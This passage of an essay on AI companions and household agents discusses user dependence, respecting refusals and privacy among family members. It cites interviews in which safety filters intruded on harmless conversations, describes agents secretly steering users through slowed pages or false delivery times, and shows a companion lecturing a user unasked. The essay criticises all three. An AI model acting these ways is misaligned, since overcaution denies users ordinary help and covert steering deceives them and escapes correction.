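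Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. When one of them mentioned a feeling to ChatGPT, its safety system took over the conversation, the tone changed, and a blue badge appeared at the bottom. The user felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling" and said "it feels like a punishment". Another reported that filters had activated during a harmless conversation about female sexual health.

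Participants minded some measures less than others. One preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which give legal and medical cautions without changing the conversation. Eom and colleagues conclude that users cared mainly about whether a safety system preserved their autonomy or felt controlling or shaming.

Abrupt changes to the product could hurt users too. When one company replaced a model, a participant described the companion as "being ripped out of my arms". If Ana's companion turned cool and formal overnight because a detector had flagged her, she might feel much the same. She would still have her original question, and she would also wonder what she had done wrong.

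All 20 participants came from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, whose members are likely to be unusually attached and articulate. The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, or whether the user who felt punished was safer for it. They do show that a protective measure can itself cause distress, which should count among the harms of a false alarm. Stigma is another reason for caution. Several participants hid their companions from other people after insults or worse, so a reply that treats the attachment as a symptom may drive someone further from the people it is meant to reconnect them with.

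### From saying nothing to saying no

An assistant has several options between staying silent and refusing. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, summarise discussions among researchers who study assistants that act without being asked. They call the aim "calibrated initiative", meaning that an agent should choose explicitly between staying passive, clarifying, recommending, warning and acting, based on timing, its confidence, the stakes, whether the step can be undone, and what the user intends. Their suggested tools include explanations of "why now", interruption budgets and permission ladders. These are items on a research agenda, and the workshop tested none of them.

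For a slow pattern like Ben's, the choices run from least to most intrusive as follows:

| Response | What Ben's agent might do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop encouraging the pattern | Stop suggesting "the usual" at 11 p.m. | Evidence that its own prompts add orders; nothing about Ben |
| Ask | Ask whether the late orders suit him | A change in his record that nothing he has said explains |
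| Describe | Tell him the weekly figures | An exact count and his permission |
| Offer a trial change | Suggest planning two suppers every Sunday for three weeks | Some sign from Ben that he wants a change |
| Help set a limit | Take no food orders after eight, at his request | A limit that he chose at a calm time |
| Decline to extend it | Take tonight's order but refuse to set up a nightly standing order | Strong evidence of serious harm, or an earlier instruction from Ben |

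The only step an assistant can take for every user without a detector is to stop adding its own encouragement. Ana's companion, for example, could stop ending its replies with an invitation to report how her partner seems tomorrow. A contented night worker would lose only a suggestion he could have typed himself. The company bears most of the loss, which may explain why this step isn't standard everywhere even though it needs so little evidence.

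The agent should ask about a pattern before describing it, because citing figures shows the user how closely the agent has been counting. The figures also have to be right. If Ben's son placed half the supper orders, the agent would offend Ben by attributing them all to him.

A trial change suits someone who is unsure. Ben can agree that three weeks would be interesting without conceding that he has a problem, and at the end both he and the agent will know more. They should choose a measure of success beforehand, such as how well he sleeps. Otherwise, he may judge the trial by how much he missed the curry on the last night.

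Limits have the best evidence, which comes from the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Ben's limit needs a delay before he can lift it and an exception, which he writes himself, for nights when he gets home from a double shift to an empty fridge.

Declining to extend a pattern is different from refusing a request. Ben, for example, still gets tonight's supper. Ana's companion might decline to interpret the same text message a fourth time in one evening but keep talking with her about something else. Carl's agent should rarely take this step, because he depends on it for food and doctors' appointments. If his errands seem to be a concern, the agent can ask him about them or offer to leave the bread and milk to him for two weeks.

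### Steering without telling

An agent could also reduce Ben's orders without talking to him. It could list his favourite restaurant last, quote a longer delivery time or make the order page slow after ten at night. Ana's companion could give duller answers at bedtime until she lost interest. Each trick might work, and none would provoke the resentment that Eom and colleagues recorded. A company might conclude from those interviews that its mistake was displaying the badge, and that it should change the model's tone without telling users.

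An assistant should raise a pattern openly rather than secretly steer the user away from it. Ben can correct a mistaken question by saying that he works nights, but he can't correct the mistake behind a slow page if he doesn't know why it is slow. When two flags in three are false, as in the earlier example, most of the people steered would have had no problem, and they would have no way of finding out that they had been steered. Some of these tricks are also lies. An agent should no more give a false delivery time than a restaurant should.

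Secrecy also hides failure. If Ben's orders fall, the developer sees a success, though Ben may be eating crisps for supper or ordering by telephone. A company that has learned to lower his orders without his noticing can also use the same methods to raise them.

Every assistant steers, since it has to list the restaurants in some order and no order is neutral. But a developer can test a given kind of steering by asking whether it would be willing to tell Ben what the agent is doing and why, and whether he could then switch it off. A menu that puts cheaper meals first because he asked for it passes, as does a published rule that the agent never suggests food after ten. The slow page fails, because the tactic would stop working as soon as he knew about it.

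### Ana's question, handled badly and well

At twenty past eleven at night, Ana tells her AI companion that her partner's only message today was "ok, night", and asks whether he still loves her. The companion answers, "You have asked me this 41 times since March. This is reassurance-seeking, and it makes anxiety worse. You should speak to a therapist." Ana asks whether it thinks something is wrong between them. "I can't keep answering that question," it replies. "Try to build trust in your relationship." Ana decides that even the companion has noticed a problem, and wakes her partner to ask him.

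Most of what the companion told her might be true. But it gave her a count she hadn't asked for and something close to a diagnosis, when she was least able to use them. Its last remark implied that trust was missing, which was what she feared. She also lost the comfort she had come for and got nothing in its place.

In a better version, the companion answers the same message with, "That's a hard one to fall asleep on. Neither of us can tell what he feels from two words, and I think you can leave it until morning." It then asks, "Could we talk about these evenings sometime when it isn't so late?" Ana agrees, and they spend a few minutes on her plans for the weekend.

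On Saturday afternoon Ana opens the companion to find a recipe. Once they have chosen one, it reminds her of what she agreed to and asks whether now is a good time. She tells it to go on. "You've often brought me the same worry about him before bed," it says. "What do you make of that?" "It helps for ten minutes," she writes, "and then I want to check again." The companion asks what she would like instead, and she says she would like to just go to sleep. It asks what a first try might look like, and she suggests writing the worry down and seeing whether it still matters at breakfast. "Shall we try that until next Saturday?" it asks. "If you write to me at night, would you like me to remind you of the note or not mention it?" She asks for the reminder.

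The bedtime reply's mix of sympathy and confidence comes from the programme for parents of anxious children. The companion doesn't withdraw, but it also doesn't assure Ana that her partner loves her, because it cannot know that. On Saturday it leaves out the number 41, since she knows she asks every night. Ana herself observes that the comfort lasts ten minutes, which the companion could not have learned from any message log.

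The weak point in her plan is that she might take the note to breakfast every day and ask her partner to settle it, which would continue the habit with her partner instead of the companion. The companion should ask about that the following Saturday.

Ana is an invented example, and she is also unusually obliging. A real user might reply on Saturday that she just wants the companion to answer the question. Nobody has yet tested this kind of conversation between a companion and its user in a trial, and some people will find even the gentle version intrusive.

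### After the answer is no

Suppose Ben hears his figures and says the suppers are worth it. The agent should accept that in a sentence, place the order and go on being as helpful as before. If its next few replies are curt or it slips a salad into the suggestions, it hasn't accepted his decision.

The agent then has to remember Ben's refusal. Otherwise, at six orders a week, the running total described earlier would trigger an alarm every fortnight, and Ben would face the same question 26 times a year. After he answers, the agent should treat six orders a week as his normal number, so that the alarm goes off only if he starts ordering more.

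The agent also needs to store what Ben refused. "Not while I'm on this rota" and "never mention my food again" are different instructions, and memory systems often drop the words that distinguish them. A useful note would record the date, his words, the reason he gave and any time he named for returning to the subject. Ben should be able to read and change it.

Silence is harder to interpret. Bell and colleagues couldn't tell whether a Drink Less user had swiped a notification away or never seen it. Ben may have been looking for his keys when his agent asked. The agent could reasonably ask once more a few weeks later and treat a second silence as a no.

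In *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should return to unresolved concerns, guided by earlier context and signs of risk instead of generic reminders. They warn that always deferring to people may overburden them when they are tired or vulnerable, and that always directing them may gradually wear down their autonomy. They illustrate the framework with examples and have not tested it on patients.

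But once Ben has considered a concern and dismissed it, the agent needs a new reason to raise it again. Another month of the same orders isn't a new reason, because he knew about the orders when he said no. An overdrawn account would be, and so would Ben saying that he is sleeping badly or spending too much on food. The agent should then say what has changed: "You told me in May that the late suppers were worth it. This week you said you were short of money for the rent. Would you like to look at them again?" If he says no again, the agent should treat the rent as something he has already considered.

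The other good reason to raise the pattern again is that the user has set a time to return to it. Ben might say in May that he'll think about it when the night shifts end in September, so the agent can ask him then. If it asks in June because his orders rose from six to seven, he may reasonably conclude that the agent disregarded his answer.

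## Household agents that act for several people

Ana can ignore a companion's poor advice, but a household agent may place an order before anyone has thought about it, and place it again the next week. The person who requests an order may also not be the one who pays for it or has to live with it.

### What the products can do

Amazon's shopping assistant can add pet food or snacks to a customer's cart every month for the customer to review and check out. It can also buy an item with the customer's default payment method once the price falls to a chosen level. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping a history of purchases and conversations across devices.

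These systems also remember things about whole families. An Amazon executive told Fortune that Alexa+ should keep track of whether anyone has fed the dog and which of each family member's restaurant suggestions were vetoed. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that subscribers to its top plan can search their camera history by asking, for example, what happened at home today. Gemini can connect such questions to saved details like a nanny's name, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026). Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that Gemini can also start a routine when a camera detects a chosen event.

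Household robots are at an earlier stage. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X that does chores on a schedule and remembers earlier conversations. The owner can book a 1X expert to guide it through chores it hasn't learned. 1X planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautions that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. For now, most household agents act through purchases, calendars and connected devices.

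### One decision, 52 deliveries

Suppose that Carl's daughter, Dora, set up his agent and pays for it. She lives in another city, and she has added bread and milk to his weekly delivery. Carl would rather walk to the shop for them. Staying in costs him 1 unit of wellbeing a week. Changing the order would cost him 3 units of effort, once, because he would have to find out how to do it and then explain himself to Dora. If he has the same present bias as Ben, with β at 0.7, his choice today looks like this:

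| Plan | Effort | Loss in the coming week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order today | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Change it next week | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | −2.8 |

Waiting looks slightly better, so Carl waits, and next week he faces the same choice. Over a year he loses 52 units to avoid 3 units of effort. If changing the order took only 1 unit of effort, he would do it today (−1 against −1.4). Amazon lets customers skip a delivery or change its frequency just by asking, which should help a lot. But Carl also has to know that the order exists and that he may change it.

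After a year, Carl's record shows 52 identical deliveries, all resulting from one decision by Dora. A running total like the one for Ben's suppers would show no rise, and a model might mistake the repetition for evidence that Carl firmly prefers delivered bread. The agent should therefore log decisions separately from deliveries, with the name of the person who made each one.

How a household uses its assistant may depend largely on settings that nobody thought about. Alexa allows voice purchases by default, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. When one person switches a home from Google Assistant to Gemini, the change applies to everyone there and cannot be undone.

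In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to a broader default, in which an agent takes over whatever it can regardless of the long-term effects on the person. They accept that routine, low-risk, reversible tasks may justify almost complete delegation. Carl's bread deliveries seem to qualify, since he can cancel any of them and go out instead. But he may not be able to reverse the effects of a year without the walk, so an agent that checks whether each delivery is reversible can still miss the loss.

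### What Baltes saw in care homes

In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts in sequence to see how staff responded to what residents did. Residents most often acted independently, while staff most often acted in ways that supported dependence. When a resident behaved dependently, staff usually helped. Even when a resident did something alone, staff were more likely to take over than to encourage it.

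A replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observed 40 residents during three 14-day periods, three months apart. Dependent self-care again brought steady support, but this time independent self-care brought no consistent response.

The observations alone don't show that care makes people dependent, although people often cite this research as evidence that it does. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, for example, argues that staff may create needs in residents who did not have them. But residents' behaviour was stable across the three occasions, and the pattern was similar for long-term and newer residents. If care made people steadily more dependent, the long-term residents should have been worse off. Perhaps the damage happens in the first weeks, or perhaps attention only keeps existing dependence going. Later attempts to change how helpers respond provide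 better evidence of cause, because older people did significantly more for themselves afterwards. Baltes and her colleagues found the same pattern in private homes, among relatives as well as staff.

An agent that only responds to requests reproduces this pattern without anyone intending it. It responds at once when Carl asks for something and does nothing when he manages alone. The comparison has limits, since residents may have valued the staff's company as much as their help, and a grocery delivery provides little company. The agent also shouldn't imitate an encouraging nurse, because few men of 79 want to be congratulated for buying a loaf of bread.

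### Helping people do things themselves

Reablement is a form of home care that tries to reverse the pattern. Carers help a person to do a task, such as making lunch, instead of doing it for them. *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden* (Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of reablement by a team from several professions working in people's homes. *Effectiveness of the Interdisciplinary Home-bAsed Reablement Programme (I-HARP) on improving functional independence* (Jeon, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with people who had dementia. Researchers are also taking the idea into care homes, where life often makes residents passive, according to the trial protocol *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)*.

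*Positive changes after a reablement program for older people in the Netherlands* (Branderhorst-Pruijssers, Metzelthin and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results, but it is a feasibility study, which mainly tests whether a programme is workable.

This evidence is hard to apply directly to Carl's agent. When several professions work with a person at once, even a clear success does not show that leaving tasks to the person caused it. The people in these programmes have also usually lost some ability already, whereas Carl could still do his own shopping when he gave it up. A 2026 review of home rehabilitation trials, *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living*, excludes programmes delivered mainly by home-help staff, although Carl's agent has more in common with a home help than with a physiotherapist.

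The practice of dividing a task into parts does carry over. Carl dislikes recorded telephone menus but may enjoy talking to the receptionist at his surgery. His agent could get through the menu and hand him the call when a person answers. He would give up some convenience, because he would have to be free when the receptionist picked up.

### Relief, and the right to take risks

Carl may have handed over his errands for good reasons. *The Process of Successful Ageing* (Baltes and Carstensen, 1996) describes a model called selective optimisation with compensation, in which people age well by concentrating on fewer goals, working at those, and using help or other means where their abilities decline. If Carl gives up shopping so that he has the energy to take his grandson fishing, his agent has given him something valuable. The same three handovers would seem much less beneficial if he spent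 his afternoons sitting in a chair.

Accepting help can be a sign of independence. In *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, residents who felt more autonomous had higher wellbeing and were more willing to rely on staff. Those who felt ashamed of their limitations felt less autonomous and asked for less help. So if the agent makes Carl feel ashamed whenever he asks for help, he may struggle up a ladder to change a light bulb himself.

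Suppose instead that Carl wants to keep walking to the shop in January, when the pavement is icy, and Dora tells the agent to order everything until spring. She is afraid he will break a hip, and she may be right. But Carl understands the risk, and the decision is his. The agent can tell him about the forecast and offer a delivery. It should not cancel his shopping list on Dora's instructions. His right to take risks also lets him stay home after hearing that the walk probably keeps him strong, and the agent should respect that choice too.

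### Whose pattern is it?

Adults can share one Alexa account and have separate profiles, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. Suppose a couple's wine orders on such an account double in the spring. The profiles can show who placed the orders, but not whether one person is drinking much more, both are drinking a little more, or they have started inviting friends to dinner.

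Often the person who creates a pattern is not the one it affects. The weekly bread is Dora's arrangement and Carl's loss. Mill's argument for leaving Ben's suppers alone does not protect it, because Dora is not risking her own health. The agent should raise a pattern first with the person whose life it changes, and that person can decide whether to involve anyone else. Paying for the agent gives Dora a narrower claim. For Carl's household, this might work as follows:

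| Person | Role | What the agent should tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | Gives orders and lives with the results | Everything it holds about him, and who has asked about him |
| Dora | Pays and set the agent up | What her card bought and for how much; anything else only if Carl agrees |
| Carl's cleaner | Appears on the hall camera but gives no orders | That the camera is there, who can search the footage and how long the company keeps it |
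| Carl's grandson, 12 | Visits on Saturdays and talks to the agent | What his parents can see |

Dora has a fair complaint about this arrangement, because she would be paying for an agent that keeps her father's secrets from her. She may stop paying, and Carl would then lose the help. The agent should explain the terms before she buys it.

People whom an agent only observes can suffer cumulative harm too. Suppose a parent asks the agent every evening what time the nanny arrived. Each request is reasonable, but after three months the parent has a record of the nanny's punctuality. The nanny never agreed to this record and may never have spoken to the agent.

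Most controls for children apply to one purchase or one answer at a time. Amazon turns off voice purchasing in its children's mode, and Google always filters answers for children whose voices it recognises. Neither measure would affect a child who has a robot tidy the bedroom every evening from the age of eight. Parents normally decide about chores, so the agent can raise this pattern with them. With a 16-year-old, the agent should usually talk to the teenager first, who will soon have to keep a room tidy without the robot. If a child is in danger, the parents need to know, but that does not entitle them to a transcript of everything the child says.

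### Control through the same features

A man who wants to control his wife can use the same features as a worried relative. He asks the agent when she left the house, when she came back and who came to the door. Each question is ordinary, but over weeks the answers let him police her movements. An agent that assesses each question separately misses the overall pattern, which courts in England and Wales consider when they judge coercive control.

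Detecting trends could make this worse. If the agent tells a husband that spending on taxis has doubled, it may reveal that his wife is going out more, perhaps to see a solicitor. Google lets household managers decide whether guests and children may search the camera history, but that setting doesn't protect the wife if her husband is the manager.

The agent can't tell a frightened husband from a controlling one by the questions he asks. It would be safer if it never gave one adult a history of another's movements without the second adult's agreement, whatever reason the first gives. This would make things harder for families like Carl's, because Dora could not find out on an icy evening whether her father had come home unless he had agreed beforehand.

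Giving each adult a log of who has asked about them would also help, but not everyone could use it safely. A controlling partner might demand to see his wife's log or punish her for reading it.

### When telling a relative betrays the user

Amazon's Alexa Together, a service for people who care for ageing relatives from a distance, was fairly careful about consent. Amazon required both the older person and the caregiver to complete the sign-up. The caregiver could see that the older person had used Alexa for entertainment, but not which song or book they had chosen. Amazon also planned to let the main caregiver set up routines remotely, so a daughter in another city could choose what Alexa did automatically for her father.

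A feed can reveal a trend even if it hides the details of each event. If Dora's feed included times and showed Carl using the radio at four every morning for a month, she would know that he was sleeping badly, although she could learn little from any single entry. Carl may have agreed to the entries without realising what they would reveal together. The agent should show him the feed as Dora would see it after three months, then ask whether he still agrees.

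Ding and colleagues give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided not to take it. If Carl missed his pill because he was confused, telling his daughter Dora would help. If he stopped taking it because it made him dizzy and he wants to discuss it with his doctor, telling her would turn his decision into a family argument. The agent should therefore ask Carl before it tells anyone.

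The agent betrays Carl if it passes on something he told it or let it see, unless he agrees, has already agreed to that kind of message to that person, or has fallen and cannot answer. Neither his age nor a choice Dora would consider foolish is a sufficient reason to tell her. If he can no longer understand his decisions, the agent should turn to whoever has the authority to make them for him, who may not be Dora.

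His agreement is also less reliable if Dora was standing beside him when he gave it. The agent could ask him again a few weeks later, when he is alone, and let him withdraw his agreement without telling her.

Dora may ask the agent how her father is. It should not lie to her, but if it normally says that he is fine and one day says that it can't discuss him, she will guess that something has happened. It would therefore have to give her the same answer whether or not he is well, such as "He'd be the best person to ask."

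Because of this discretion, some people who deteriorate slowly and refuse to let the agent tell anyone will come to harm that a relative could have prevented. The agent can urge Carl to call his daughter and offer to place the call. If he understands the risk and still refuses, the agent has to keep the matter private, because people who expect it to report them will withhold information, including what it would need in an emergency.

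### Orders that expire and tasks that people share

A standing order could end unless somebody renews it. Carl's reluctance to change the order would then work in his favour, because the bread would stop coming if he did nothing. But if all his groceries stopped, he might go hungry. The right response to silence depends on what the household loses when an order lapses:

| Standing order | If nobody answers the reminder |
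|---|---|
| Ben's late suppers | The order ends, and he can order again whenever he likes |
| Carl's main groceries | The order continues, and the agent asks again in a few days |
| A robot tidying Carl's kitchen | The robot pauses for a week, and Carl then decides whether he missed it |

Too many renewals would teach people to approve everything without reading it. A periodic review at a time the user picks could replace most of them. Carl might choose the first Sunday of every third month. The agent would list the jobs it does now that he did himself a year ago, and ask whether he wants any back. This would show a gradual handover that a count of requests misses. But a long list might make him feel old, so the agent should keep it short and include what he has gained, such as his Saturdays with his grandson.

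The agent can also offer to do a job with him. It could find three appointments and let him choose and confirm one, or read out a recipe while he cooks. This takes longer than doing the job for him, and on a bad day he may want it done without discussion. He should be able to say so without giving a reason.

Separate memories for each person would prevent many unwanted disclosures. Anyone who uses a household's devices may now be able to access notes that people ask Alexa+ to remember. Users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted something like a browser's incognito window, or a way to switch between separate memories. *AIM* (2026), a design for agents with several users, keeps preferences and personal requests private but allows a memory to be shared if the user marks it as shared or if it is "beneficial to all". The second condition is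 too loose for a home, because a model might well decide that everyone would benefit from knowing that one of them fell in the bath.

It also matters whether private memories are withheld from the model or left for the model to keep private. *MuPPET* (2026) tests privacy in group conversations, using an assistant that belongs to one member. The assistant's instructions contain that person's private memories alongside the group's shared ones, so only the model's judgement keeps the private ones out of its replies. A household agent that never loaded Carl's notes while talking to Dora could not repeat them to her, but it also could not use them to protect him. If Dora ordered grapefruit, for example, the agent would not know that Carl's medicine makes grapefruit unsafe for him. A separate check could detect the conflict and prompt Dora to ask Carl first without giving the reason, though she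 might guess it.

To keep its memories of each person separate, the agent has to know who is speaking. Alexa can recognise a person's voice, but Amazon warns that this may stop working if the person deletes the recordings it relies on. Carl would have to let the company store a model of his voice to keep his affairs private from his daughter.

An agent that keeps a separate memory for each person can also miss a harmful trend that no single record reveals. Dora might tell the agent on Sunday that her father, Carl, sounded breathless on the telephone, and on Tuesday Carl might ask it to take over the shopping. If the agent doesn't connect the two, it will treat his request as a matter of convenience. It could avoid this without passing on what Dora said, by asking her on Sunday whether she has told Carl what she noticed.
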